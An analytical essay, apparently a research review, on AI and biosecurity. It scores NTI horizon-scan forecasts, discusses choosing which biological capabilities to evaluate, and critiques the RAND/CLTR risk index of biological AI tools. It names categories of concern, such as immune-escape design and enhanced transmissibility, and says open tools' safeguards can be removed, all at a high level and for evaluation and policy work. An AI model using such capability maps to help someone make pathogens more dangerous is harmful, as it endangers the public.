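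Teran expected that within 6 to 18 months AI agents (models that can plan and carry out a series of steps) would work better with biological tools, particularly for analysing data. She also expected more automated laboratories in that period, better protein and genome models, and systems that could design, test and refine molecules in a continuous loop. Within 2 to 5 years, she thought language models would probably run biological workflows as well as human experts, and researchers might be able to specify a biological function and have an AI system produce something that performs it. She still expected models to struggle with anything far from their training data.

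Her experts disagreed about genome models like Evo, which some called revolutionary and others found underwhelming. The bacteriophage result could support either opinion. They also disagreed about whether the existing data was good enough. Some felt that "we have all the data points we need" and lacked only a clever enough model, while others thought the data too messy and incomplete for a major advance.

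If the models need new data to gain a dangerous capability, watching for new datasets gives an early warning, as the National Academies hoped. If the existing data are enough, a better algorithm could produce the same capability without that warning. Teran does not report how many of the 21 experts held each view.

The Spring 2026 edition covered material collected up to 1 April and described the period as one of steady, incremental progress. The bigger news was in policy, where two US senators had introduced a bill to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Some experts also complained that nobody had stated how much risk was acceptable. Others said researchers had rather neglected using language models to suggest better questions for an experiment.

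Within the same month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the first version of GPT-Rosalind. Teran had to write an addendum, whose heading described the changes in language models as "step-changes". On Anthropic's own test of biological data analysis, Mythos solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. But Teran thought Mythos's most striking abilities were in cybersecurity, so the addendum does not flatly contradict the main text. Still, the scan needed a correction within a month of its cut-off date, which shows that a six-monthly schedule suits this field poorly.

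There appears to have been no third edition by late November 2026, although one would be due about now.

### Checking the Winter forecasts

Teran judged in the Spring edition that events were continuing largely as expected. That is weak evidence, because she was assessing her own forecasts, gave no criteria and had stopped collecting material within weeks of publishing them. A somewhat better check is possible in late 2026, when some forecasts may already have come true. It is still too early to say that any has failed, because the forecast period of 6 to 18 months ends in mid-2027 if counted from the interviews, or in September 2027 if counted from publication. Teran did not say which she meant.

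The forecast about AI agents and biological tools has come true. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind with a plug-in that connects its coding agent to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and Teran found that coding agents had already made computational biology more accessible by the spring. She had also said that agents for designing proteins might develop more slowly. OpenAI's November results on protein design suggest otherwise, although her forecast was too tentative to be proved wrong.

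Continuous loops of design and testing also arrived, sooner than Teran had forecast. By 1 April, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had shown GPT-5 designing and carrying out 36,000 experiments in such a loop. This happened within weeks of the Winter edition's publication, if not earlier, so readers had almost no warning from the forecast. She had been writing specifically about new proteins and genomes, but her short account of the experiments does not say what they produced.

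Automated laboratories had made less progress. The Winter forecast was that they would spread faster and move "towards fully automated rooms with zero human requirements". In the spring, experts told Teran that remote-controlled laboratories could automate particular jobs but could not handle the variety of work a human researcher does. The forecast looks optimistic, but it is too vague to score because a laboratory can move towards full automation for decades without getting there.

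The forecast of protein and genome models with "higher fidelity" is also too vague, because Teran gave no measure of fidelity that anyone could look up later. RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool released in December 2025, is about ten times faster than its predecessor, but speed is not a measure of fidelity. Teran could have used the bacteriophage result to forecast that a quarter of the genomes in a similar experiment would work, up from one in nineteen, which would have been easy to check.

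Her statement that the next 18 months would probably be "pivotal" for safety practices can't be scored, because it is hard to imagine what would count against it.

Two clear successes out of four forecasts is respectable, but both concerned developments already well under way. The forecasts for 2 to 5 years ahead are harder, and the first of them can be judged in late 2027.

The Spring edition also shows how easy it is to ask the wrong question. Teran wrote that it was unclear whether the DNA screening bill would advance within 18 months. Biosecurity experts cared about whether suppliers would have to screen their orders, which a government can require without passing this bill. In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire listed a *Science* article on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which its headline described as a way to deter bioterrorism. A forecast about the screening requirement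 would have been more useful.

### What a scan loses without probabilities

Teran, in *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, compares a horizon scan to a weather forecast. The comparison is a good one, except that weather forecasts can be tested against the weather that follows. If forecasters give a 70% chance of rain on many days over a year, it should rain on about 70% of those days. NTI's scans contain no probabilities and no rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, so nobody can test them in this way.

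The words "likely" and "may" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and both can feel afterwards that the forecast was right. Readers also can't tell whether the experts became more or less confident between the Winter and Spring editions. And NTI can't learn which of its experts are good at forecasting, which matters if, as Hemming and colleagues found, experience doesn't indicate forecasting skill.

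An example of a forecast that could be scored is "There is a 60% chance that, by 30 June 2027, at least one commercial laboratory will let outside customers order a full cycle of protein design and testing that runs without human intervention." (The 60% figure is invented.) The organisers would need to name the source they will use to judge the outcome, and preferably a backup. Hemming and colleagues could not score their question about stranded turtles because the people who collected the data changed their methods during the study.

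A narrative is useful too, because it can include explanations that a list of percentages cannot. Teran could explain why companies were keeping more of their data private, and how this might limit misuse but also make it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do. An open interview can also raise issues the organisers had not thought of, as happened with the thinking partners. Precise numbers can also mislead, and both bioengineering groups declined to rank their final twenty issues because the scores differed so little.

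NTI could keep the narrative and also ask the same experts to privately estimate probabilities for ten questions with set resolution dates, discuss them and then answer again. This would add some work to each edition, mostly in writing good questions, but within two years the scans would have a track record. Researchers have already used this method, called IDEA, in biosecurity and intelligence analysis, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*.

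### How scans go wrong

The most basic problem is that the list depends on who takes part. The 2020 bioengineering list differed substantially from the 2017 one, and Kemp and colleagues thought the new participants were part of the reason. They had recruited more widely than the 2017 group, but most of their experts still came from rich countries, and too few came from industry and government. The workshop then lost its participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

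Volunteers are not a random sample of experts either. Writing about medical trials, Jiang and colleagues warn that people eager to take part may hold stronger opinions than those who aren't, and they advise organisers to record why others decline. NTI invites earlier participants back for continuity, which makes editions easier to compare but also means asking people whether their own predictions are coming true. It would help to include in each edition a few experts who had no part in the last one and don't belong to the Forum.

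Scans can also favour what is new over what is important. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, participants scored issues from 1 to 1,000 and were supposed to give a well-known issue a 1, however much damage it might do. This suits readers who already know about problems such as climate change. In biosecurity, it would be dangerous if officials mistook such a list for a ranking of threats, because an old weakness that nobody has fixed would not appear on it.

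Scoring novelty and importance separately would solve much of this. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring their criteria separately but decided it would be too much work for too little benefit. In practice their preference for novelty was fairly mild, and on average 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list. NTI's scans do better here because Teran also follows old problems, such as the shortage of data, which appears in both editions.

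Publication is often slow. The 2017 bioengineering scan came out a year after its workshop. The 2020 scan took more than seven months, during which a pandemic began. NTI publishes faster, but the main text of its Spring edition describes the meeting of the American and Chinese presidents on 14 and 15 May as a future event, while Teran's post introducing the edition discusses what an American minister said after it. Peer review is worth some delay for a list that looks twenty years ahead. For a forecast of the next six months, it would be better to post dated entries online as the interviews come in and keep the longer report for trends.

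A malicious reader could learn from a published list of threats which ideas specialists find plausible and which ones nobody is guarding against. The 2020 bioengineering scan included the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain, and the organisers published all the participants' anonymous scores. This was probably harmless, because the entry describes what a government might want to do with such chemicals, not how to make them. A scan of AI and biology may turn up more specific ideas, especially if it uses devil's advocates, whose job is to think of things that others haven't.

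A team can publish the trend and keep the details within a small group, after someone who did not work on the scan has checked the draft for details to withhold. However, readers then have to take the withheld reasoning on trust, and the people who could reduce a danger may not hear about it. In the Spring edition, Teran reported analysts' concern that the screening bill relied too much on comparing orders with known sequences. A malicious reader might learn a little from this, but analysts had already raised the concern, and the legislators who could still amend the bill needed to know about it.

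## Choosing which biological capabilities to evaluate

When a scan turns up more than anyone can test, expert groups have tried to choose what to evaluate by starting from the harm they fear and working back to the abilities that would make it more likely. This is a more careful approach than picking whatever is easiest to test, which with a chatbot usually means asking questions that have known answers.

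### From a threat model to a test

NTI's plan for its working group on evaluation practice sets a demanding standard for claiming that a test result shows a change in biological risk. The evaluator needs a threat model and evidence that the capability would weaken a bottleneck in that model or make the harm more severe.

The same standard helps an evaluator decide what to test. The dairy's first threat model was a rival with no trained cheesemaker, whose bottleneck was the cracking rind, so the dairy should test whether an AI model can diagnose failed cheeses. A second rival might be a large creamery whose trained cheesemakers can fix a cracked rind without help, so the same test wouldn't measure the threat they pose. But they can't breed a culture that makes a better cheese than the dairy's, so the dairy would test whether an AI tool can design one. The dairy then works out how much each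 rival could cost it and starts with the test for the one that could cost it more.

NTI's group plans to distinguish between AI that helps people with little expertise cause biological harm and AI that expands what capable people can do. It expects a model's ability to troubleshoot and use scientific tools to be better evidence of risk than its knowledge, if that ability lets someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

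Researchers led by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took the bottlenecks that the National Academies had identified in 2018 for eleven kinds of biological capability, and listed AI developments that might weaken each one (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*). For practical difficulties in the laboratory, they listed language models that help with troubleshooting, and models that plan experiments or direct laboratory robots. For gaps in knowledge, such as a poor understanding of how a complex trait arises, they listed models trained on biological data. Chatbots and biological AI tools therefore need different tests, because they might weaken different bottlenecks.

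Pannu and colleagues also criticised what early studies had measured. RAND's exercise and a similar OpenAI study had assessed people's plans for a biological attack, but "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and hard to apply to a tool that produces only protein sequences. A competent plan is also not enough to carry out an attack, and a laboratory accident can cause an outbreak without any plan. They would rather ask whether a model meaningfully increases the likelihood of large-scale harm, whatever the user intends.

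In early 2024, AI developers had not agreed on which biological capabilities to test. Pannu and colleagues reviewed what twelve developers had published by 15 March 2024. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their biological evaluations in detail, and six had published nothing about such evaluations. Developers publish far more now, but NTI's group still plans to identify capabilities that current evaluations omit or measure poorly.

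### The Johns Hopkins capabilities of concern

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI Safety Institute, recommends evaluating models for two broad capabilities. The first is greatly simplifying or speeding up the return of dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The second is substantially helping someone to create new pathogens or new variants of existing ones. Both cover only agents that could start a pandemic in people or its equivalent in animals or plants.

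These criteria are too broad to test directly. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) draws on a May 2024 US policy on overseeing risky biological research for more specific ones. The policy's Category 1 lists nine research outcomes that call for a risk assessment, and Category 2, which covers pathogens with pandemic potential, lists four.

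| What the research might change or achieve | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How easily a pathogen spreads | Yes | Yes, in people |
| How severe a disease it causes | Yes | Yes, in people |
| Whether existing immunity protects against it | Yes | Yes, in people |
| How toxic a toxin is | Yes | |
| How well a pathogen or toxin survives in the environment or disperses | Yes | |
| Which hosts or tissues it affects | Yes | |
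| Whether standard tests detect it | Yes | |
| Whether medical treatment works against it | Yes | |
| How susceptible a population is | Yes | |
| Re-creating or obtaining a pathogen with pandemic potential | | Yes |

Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome with AI capabilities. In most rows, the main capability is designing or predicting the trait. They often add methods for collecting data on a trait quickly and in bulk, because somebody could train a later model on the data. In the last row, the concern is instead an AI system that helps with the practical work or does it unaided. They call the list illustrative. They judged that only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and validated by 2025. It came out of research on forecasting how viruses evolve.

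The list draws on an older policy because biologists and officials had already spent years working out which experiments are dangerous. They had also used their conclusions to decide what scientists should publish, which is close to the question of what a model should reveal. The preprint used an earlier set of seven categories, so the list has already changed once with US policy. Borrowing from that policy saves evaluators from starting again, but it ties a list meant for international use to the decisions of one government.

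Pannu and colleagues advise against building tests around particular pathogens. Biotechnologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a dangerous trait could appear in something that isn't on any list of regulated organisms. Officials who rely on such a list may also stop looking for new dangers. But lists are easy to follow, and Pannu and colleagues think they still work for controlling who may keep the organisms.

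They give the same advice about threat scenarios, and cite an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. This is mostly compatible with NTI's insistence on a threat model. An evaluator can test how well a tool predicts a trait without considering who might misuse it, but judging whether a good score matters requires assuming an attacker with some level of skill and equipment. That description can be fairly general and need not predict a specific plot.

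Testing every model for even a short list of capabilities would be expensive. The Center suggested starting with biological AI tools whose developers claim a capability of concern, tools trained on highly sensitive data, and tools trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, a threshold it said would need regular revision. It also suggested reusing biologists' existing tests of how well a tool works. These tests can also measure danger, because the same ability often makes a tool both useful and dangerous. One public collection has 217 datasets for checking how well a model predicts the effects of changes to proteins.

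### The case for putting pandemics first

Both papers recommend that evaluators begin with capabilities that could lead to a pandemic. One reason is that nobody can test a model for every accident or crime it might contribute to. Another is that a contagious pathogen can keep spreading after its release, when there may be little chance of stopping it, whereas the harm from a toxin is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the usual priorities of laboratory safety, which gives more attention to common, smaller accidents.

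They also argue that a narrow focus protects useful research, which can otherwise be delayed. The National Academies report that vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 against mpox could not get access at first, because its developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. The researchers got permission after several weeks.

Deciding which capabilities belong at the top is harder. The Center's submission names five that experts from several fields had agreed were particularly concerning. Broadly, these are designing variants that evade immunity, helping a pathogen to spread, adapting animal pathogens to people, making a pathogen harm some populations selectively, and predicting from genomic data how a disease will spread. Such prediction is also a normal aim of public health. The last three capabilities appear only in Category 1 of the 2025 list, so an evaluator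 who followed the paper's advice to start with Category 2 would postpone most of the experts' shortlist. The categories seem to be a rough guide to consequences at best.

A bigger objection is that smaller harms may get little attention. The larger harm usually has the larger expected loss, but not always. Suppose copies of the dairy's cheese would cost it £100 at one village market and £1 million in a supermarket chain. If the chances are 50% and 0.1%, the expected losses are £50 and £1,000, so the dairy should worry more about the supermarket copies, even though they are much less likely. But the dairy is testing an AI model, so it needs to know how much the model adds to each expected loss. If the model raises the chance of copies at the village market from 50% to 90% and doesn't help a rival who wants to supply supermarkets, it adds £40 to the first expected loss and nothing to the second.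 A dairy that ranked the threats only by consequence would test for help with supermarket copies first, when it should start with the village market.

Pannu and colleagues reply that all the listed capabilities deserve assessment, and that pandemic risks should only be assessed first. That is reasonable if evaluators eventually assess them all. It would be safer to reserve some testing for smaller harms that AI already makes easier.

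### What the National Academies judged possible

According to the National Academies, there was at least one such harm in 2025. Their committee studied biological AI tools, not chatbots, and asked how much AI added to what people could already do. It separated three tasks.

- *Designing molecules.* Existing tools could design and redesign toxins, but the committee expected any harm to be local. One protein is much easier to produce than a virus, although somebody would still have to make and test it.
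- *Modifying existing pathogens.* Tools might model a few specific features related to the severity of a disease. They were limited by scarce and messy data, and by the number of interacting causes behind such traits.
- *Designing a virus from nothing.* The committee knew of no tool that could do this, and of no dataset that could train one. It thought this capability would be AI's largest potential contribution to a pandemic-scale threat.

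A large dataset can still lack the measurements a model needs. Researchers had deposited more than 15 million sequences of the Covid-19 virus in one repository, but the National Academies point out that they had measured traits such as immune escape for only a small fraction of them. A model can learn from the rest which sequences occur, but not much about how their differences affect the virus. Better data exist for some harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, but researchers working with those viruses still needed repeated rounds of design and testing. The National Academies committee also suspected that viral evolution might be partly unpredictable, like the weather, however good the models become.

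The easiest of the three tasks was therefore the one with the smallest consequences. An evaluator who puts pandemics first will spend a lot of time confirming that tools cannot do something. This is still worth doing because it provides a baseline for detecting change. Pannu and colleagues observe that it would be very informative to learn that most biological AI tools lack the capabilities of concern.

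### Triggers for a new assessment

The committee's "if-then" strategy is meant to catch such a change early. The recommendation, addressed to the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, gives four examples:

| If this happens | Then do this |
|---|---|
| Researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease | Test whether models can predict or design severity |
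| Good viral sequence data linked to records of outbreaks become available | Check for new models of how viruses spread |
| Models can infer from sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread | Watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more dangerous |
| Models can predictably generate a new virus that replicates | Assess the risk of weapons development |

Naming the triggers beforehand makes it harder for officials to explain away an advance after it happens. But the examples include no numbers. The committee wanted the agencies to add measures and thresholds, and without these, people can disagree about whether a trigger has been met.

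The AI-designed bacteriophages are a good test of this. Some could replicate, but most failed, which hardly counts as "predictably". The fourth trigger also does not specify what the virus has to infect. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the bacteriophages meet it.

The committee formally concluded only that AI tools could not be used to design and then build replicating agents *with epidemic or pandemic potential*, which is narrower than its statement that no tool could design a virus from nothing. The bacteriophages do not contradict this conclusion. They infect bacteria, and making one that works is little evidence of whether a model could predict how a new virus would behave in the human body or spread between people. Still, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, notes concerns among some specialists that similar methods might work for small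 viruses with pandemic potential. The experiment is enough to meet the trigger for reassessment.

The second judgement, about modifying existing pathogens, is also somewhat in doubt. According to the same paper, biological models increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments, including which hosts a virus can infect. Better predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed, though they can still be wrong.

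The committee's third source of reassurance was that somebody has to make whatever a model designs, and biological AI tools do not make this easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also notes that people have to make and test AI designs to find out whether they are useful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes several such steps between a design and any harm. But the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, judges that the physical bottlenecks "still matter, but they are weakening". The committee excluded chatbots from its study, so it did not assess how much a chatbot that is good at troubleshooting might help with the practical work.

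### Agents that operate biological tools

A chatbot and a biological tool can each look fairly safe alone but be more worrying together. Suppose the dairy tests a chatbot that cannot design a cheese culture and a design program that only a programmer can operate, and both pass. If the chatbot can operate the program, a rival with no programmer can design cultures, and neither test would have revealed this.

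*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published on 31 July 2026, examines how AI agents could change the use of biological tools. Many of these tools require users to type commands, prepare data in the right format, interpret technical output and pass it to another tool. An AI agent may be able to do much of this for them, which would make existing tools usable by people with less expertise, without any advance in biology. An agent might also extend what experts can do by combining tools into longer projects that would be difficult to manage by hand.

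The Forum therefore wants evaluators to test agents and tools in combination. The tests should cover whether an agent picks a suitable tool, completes multi-step work, improves a design over repeated attempts, and can reproduce the abilities of a tool whose developers have restricted access to it.

The brief describes its findings as preliminary and contains no experiments of its own. Most of its claims are about what agents may do, but it cites an initial RAND assessment from June 2026, which found that agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. OpenAI's plug-in for GPT-Rosalind is further evidence that these combinations already exist, so an evaluator who tests only the underlying model is not testing the system that customers use.

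There are far too many combinations of general-purpose models and biological tools to test them all. Ten models and the 1,107 tools in the count cited earlier would make 11,070 pairs, and combinations with more than one tool would add to that. An evaluator can use the threat model to pick one bottleneck, find the few tools relevant to it and test whether an agent using them gets a user past that step. Scores for individual tools can shorten the list further.

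### What a list can miss, and what it can give away

A list based on past research policy may miss new routes to harm. Pannu and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the old categories were unlikely to capture the risks of combining several AI capabilities. The journal version omits that sentence but still notes that nobody had assessed how such combinations change the risk.

The list is better suited to new biological methods, because its rows describe outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, that stay relevant however someone achieves them. It covers practical help less well. Only the last row of the table deals with an AI system that assists in the laboratory or helps someone obtain a pathogen, and the Frontier Model Forum is also concerned about agents that coordinate tasks and adapt plans when something goes wrong. This gap is understandable because the list was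 written mainly for biological AI tools. Evaluators of general-purpose models should add troubleshooting and tool use, as NTI's group plans to do, and reserve a few tests for anything new found in the next horizon scan.

The other worry, as with a published scan, is that malicious people could learn from the list what to look for. The categories can guide a search. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used similar ones to screen about 52,000 papers on bioRxiv, a public server for biology preprints, with keyword filters and a language model. They wanted to find out how much research of concern was already public, but someone who meant harm could run a similar search.

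Publishing the categories of dangerous capability reveals little, because the US government had published them before Pannu and colleagues borrowed them, and people already know that a more contagious disease would be worse. The danger comes from publishing detailed tests, which might show exactly what a model can do and how to get it to do it. Some companies keep their tests private for this reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest a secure system through which developers could share tests with one another and with governments.

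When a company keeps its tests private, it is hard for outsiders to know whether it tested the right things. The company could reduce this problem by publishing which capabilities on the list it tested, which it skipped and why, while keeping the test questions private. Readers could then see, for example, if a company had tested its model's knowledge of biology many times but had never tested its ability to operate biological tools.

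## Ranking biological AI tools by misuse risk

Experts use published information to sort biological AI tools by risk, and save hands-on tests for those that look most worrying. There are more than a thousand tools, too many to test them all properly, since even one takes specialists, computing time and sometimes laboratory work. The most ambitious attempt at sorting them is probably the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025.

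### From 1,131 tools to 57

The team first defined eight categories of tool, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND Europe presentation (Zakaria, 2026). Three are for designing or altering proteins, small biological molecules, and genes or whole genomes, respectively. A fourth is for viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry gene therapy into a patient's cells. Two more are for predicting, respectively, a pathogen's properties and how it interacts with its host. Of the last two, one covers vaccine design and models of the immune system, and the other covers the planning, simulation and automation of experiments.

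A search then found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. Of these, 890 came from the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. A literature search alone would have missed about a fifth of them.

The team judged that 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities, meaning abilities close to the best available, and scored 57 of them. It chose the 57 to cover a range of tasks, kinds of software and abilities that someone could misuse. They are therefore not a random sample, and the 310 tools left unscored might have been just as capable.

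Each of the 57 finalists was then assessed on its misuse-relevant capability, meaning what it could contribute to causing harm, and on its maturity and availability, meaning how well developed it is and how easily people can get it. A composite score combines these and places each tool in one of three groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the page for a follow-up project, gives the number of tools in the top two groups.

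| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the tools in the top group were fully open source, which works out at eight of the 13.

The 23% applies only to the 57 finalists, which the team chose from the most capable tools. The share of all 1,131 tools that are dangerous is unknown, because nobody scored the other 1,074. Dividing 13 by 1,131 gives about 1%, but that assumes every unscored tool is safe.

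### How a release can change a rating

Suppose a university group writes a program that designs cheese cultures, and the dairy wants to know how much to worry. It scores the program from 1 to 5 for capability, maturity and availability. It averages the last two scores and multiplies the result by the capability score. A total of 15 or more is red, a total from 9 up to 15 is amber, and anything lower needs no immediate action. (These scales and this rule are invented for the example and are not the index's own.)

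The program designs excellent cultures but often crashes, so the dairy gives it 4 for capability and 3 for maturity. Its availability depends on how the university releases it.

| Release | Availability | Average of maturity and availability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers only | 1 | 2 | 8 | No immediate action |
| Public website, with the program kept on the university's computers | 3 | 3 | 12 | Amber |
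| Free for anyone to download and modify | 5 | 4 | 16 | Red |

The program can go from the lowest rating to the highest without getting any better at designing cheese.

Multiplying the two scores is better than adding them because a tool that can't do any harm isn't a threat, however easy it is to get. A program that only draws cheese labels might get 1 for capability and 5 for maturity and availability combined, which multiply to 5. If the dairy added the scores instead, the label program would get 6, the same as the culture program in its restricted form.

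A rating raised by an open release can't easily fall again. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that developers have no effective way to monitor or control an open tool, because anyone can keep a copy and change it. If the university took its program down after a month, the dairy should leave the availability score at 5.

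Restricting access may also protect less than the score suggests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents may become able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from public papers and open-source software. If an agent could do this with the culture program, the dairy should raise the program's availability score, even if the university still gave access only to approved researchers.

### Scoring the change instead of the tool

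Another approach is to score what someone might do with a tool. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (February 2026) presents a method for assessing AI-assisted changes to the functions of viruses. Experts score how severe the consequences of a change would be and how much skill someone would need to make it.

The dairy could score changes to a rival's cheese in the same way, again with invented numbers. It rates each change from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for ease, then multiplies the two scores. A slightly creamier copy scores 2 for severity and 4 for ease, because most cheesemakers could make it, so its total is 8. A copy that nobody can tell from the original scores 5 for severity but 1 for ease, because only a few specialists could make it, so its total is 5. If a new AI tool lets an ordinary cheesemaker produce the perfect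 copy, the ease score rises to 4 and the total to 20. The severity score stays at 5, because a perfect copy is no worse for the dairy than before.

Scoring severity and skill separately is useful because the skill scores are likely to go out of date sooner. A more contagious disease will probably be about as bad in two years as it is today, but producing one may take less skill with each new generation of models. Experts can keep most of their severity scores and spend their time reassessing skill. They are also more likely to disagree about skill, since they already disagree about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge.

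Scores for changes can't replace scores for tools, though, because an official with a list of worrying changes still has to find out which tools help with them.

### How few tools have safeguards

Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools (about 11) had any safeguards, according to a survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The survey appears to be by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes Epoch AI's collection of more than 360 biological models.

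The 3% figure is probably out of date. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) enlarges the database to 1,196 models and adds releases since September 2024, so the figure seems to describe tools now at least two years old.

The figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because many biological tools do nothing that a malicious person would want, and their developers have no reason to add safeguards. Even among the 57 tools on the index's final list, which the team picked from the most capable ones, about half needed no immediate action. It would be more useful to know how many of the 13 red tools have safeguards. Adding safeguards to the eight red tools that are open might achieve little, since users can remove them.

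### Judging a tool by its paper

The index's biggest weakness is that its ratings are based on what people have written about the tools. The LessWrong post *We need more empirical research on biological AI* argues that a catalogue can record a model's size, whether anyone can download it and whether its developer reports safeguards, but does not necessarily show what the model enables. The post reports little published work that measures such capabilities directly, and says there is probably little classified work either.

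A paper can make a tool seem more or less capable than it is. Its authors want to show the tool at its best, so they may report tasks it does well, which can lead readers to overestimate how it would perform on others. But they usually have no reason to look for harmful uses, so the paper may not mention a dangerous ability.

The index was meant only as a first sort. Zakaria says it helps prioritise tools for deeper assessment, and recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority ones. This answers the criticism well, as long as somebody runs the tests. Until then, a red rating indicates a possible risk that testing has not confirmed.

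Underrating a dangerous tool is also much worse than overrating a harmless one. If the team wrongly rates a harmless tool red, testers will waste some time on it and then find out, but if it puts a dangerous tool in the bottom group, nobody may look at that tool again. Testers should therefore also examine a few randomly chosen tools from the 29 that needed no immediate action, to see how often the paper ratings miss a dangerous one.

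Some developers doubt that the tools themselves are hazardous. Rivera reports that several protein designers at a January 2025 workshop argued that a design becomes a hazard only when someone makes it, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory screening. Rivera accepts that this is true now but expects better tools to need fewer attempts, and would rather catch a threat at the design stage than wait for physical harm. The designers' argument seems stronger against restricting tools than against ranking them. A ranking burdens developers fairly little unless somebody acts on it, and it can also show that most tools should be left alone.

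Rivera's complaint about threat models is harder to answer. Developers can't tell which tools deserve managed access (controls on who may use a tool and how) without a clear account of the threat. A tool valuable to a well-equipped laboratory may be useless to a beginner, and a single rating can't reflect both. Zakaria lists threat modelling and cost-benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments.

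*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sorts kinds of biological AI into tiers by capability, accessibility and potential consequences, and describes the tiers as a heuristic for governance, not a validated score. It rates protein design as only a moderate concern, but as a leading one when the user can also have the designs made. In the index, however, protein engineering had more tools that called for immediate action than any other category (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). Both findings can hold because a category that is moderately risky overall can contain several very capable tools. A category with more finalists is also more likely to include one that calls for immediate action.

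### Disagreement inside a score

Suppose two experts score the downloadable version of the cheese program. One gives it 5 for capability because she thinks the cultures it designs are superb, while the other gives it 2 because he thinks they would never survive in a real cellar. Both give it an average of 4 for maturity and availability.

| | Capability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5 | 20 | Red |
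| Second expert | 2 | 8 | No immediate action |
| Average of the two | 3.5 | 14 | Amber |

The program is rated amber, though neither expert agrees with that rating. An official who saw only the final rating would think the experts were mildly worried, when they disagree about whether the program works. If the assessment reported the range of scores, it would be obvious that somebody could settle the question by making a few of the cultures.

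Tools can also get the same composite score for different reasons. A total of 12 might belong to a powerful program on a restricted website or to a weaker one that anybody can download. The dairy should ask the university to keep the restrictions on the powerful program, but it is too late to restrict the weaker one, so there the dairy might do better to watch for improved versions. Anyone who acts on a composite score should therefore also see the component scores.

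A composite ranking is still useful. An official with 57 tools to consider can decide where to start more quickly from three groups than from a long table of separate judgements. The groups also avoid false precision, as long as nobody treats a tool just above a boundary as very different from one just below it.

### A list without names

The index does not name the finalists. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a precaution, which is plausible because a public list of the red tools would show a malicious reader which ones to try first. That reader could download eight of them straight away.

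But outsiders can't check a rating if they don't know which tool it belongs to. A biologist who had used one of the red tools for years might know that it fails on most real problems, but couldn't use that knowledge to challenge the rating. Manlangit and colleagues had this problem in April 2026, when they tried to find out which American and British policies applied to protein-engineering tools. They had to build a substitute list of 361 models from Epoch AI's data. They could assign only 103 of the models to a country, and the list left out some of the field's most influential tools. A longer effort than their short hackathon project might have produced a better list, but it couldn't have confirmed that the list matched the index's.

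The team could have its ratings checked without making the tools' names public. It could give the names to a second group of experts, ask them to score the tools independently and then publish how often the two groups agreed. It could also privately tell the developers of each red tool about its rating, since they are best placed to correct a mistake or reconsider their next release.

### Keeping the ratings current

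Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. If developers have kept up that pace, many of today's leading tools are too new to be in the index.

A tool may need a new rating even if it hasn't changed. Coding agents have made computational biology more accessible, as NTI noted in its spring scan, so an expert who rated a tool hard to use in early 2025 might not do so now. Zakaria warns that technical complexity does not make a tool safe. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to consider the AI system operating a tool as well as the tool's maturity.

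RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static. It intends to address this with the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated platform. Software would search the web for new tools, and a language model specialised in the field would do a first screening based on their technical descriptions. Experts would then assess the tools that most needed their attention. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments and early warnings.

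Much of this does not exist yet. In August 2026, RAND still described the observatory as a project in development and said it would add the automated searches "eventually".

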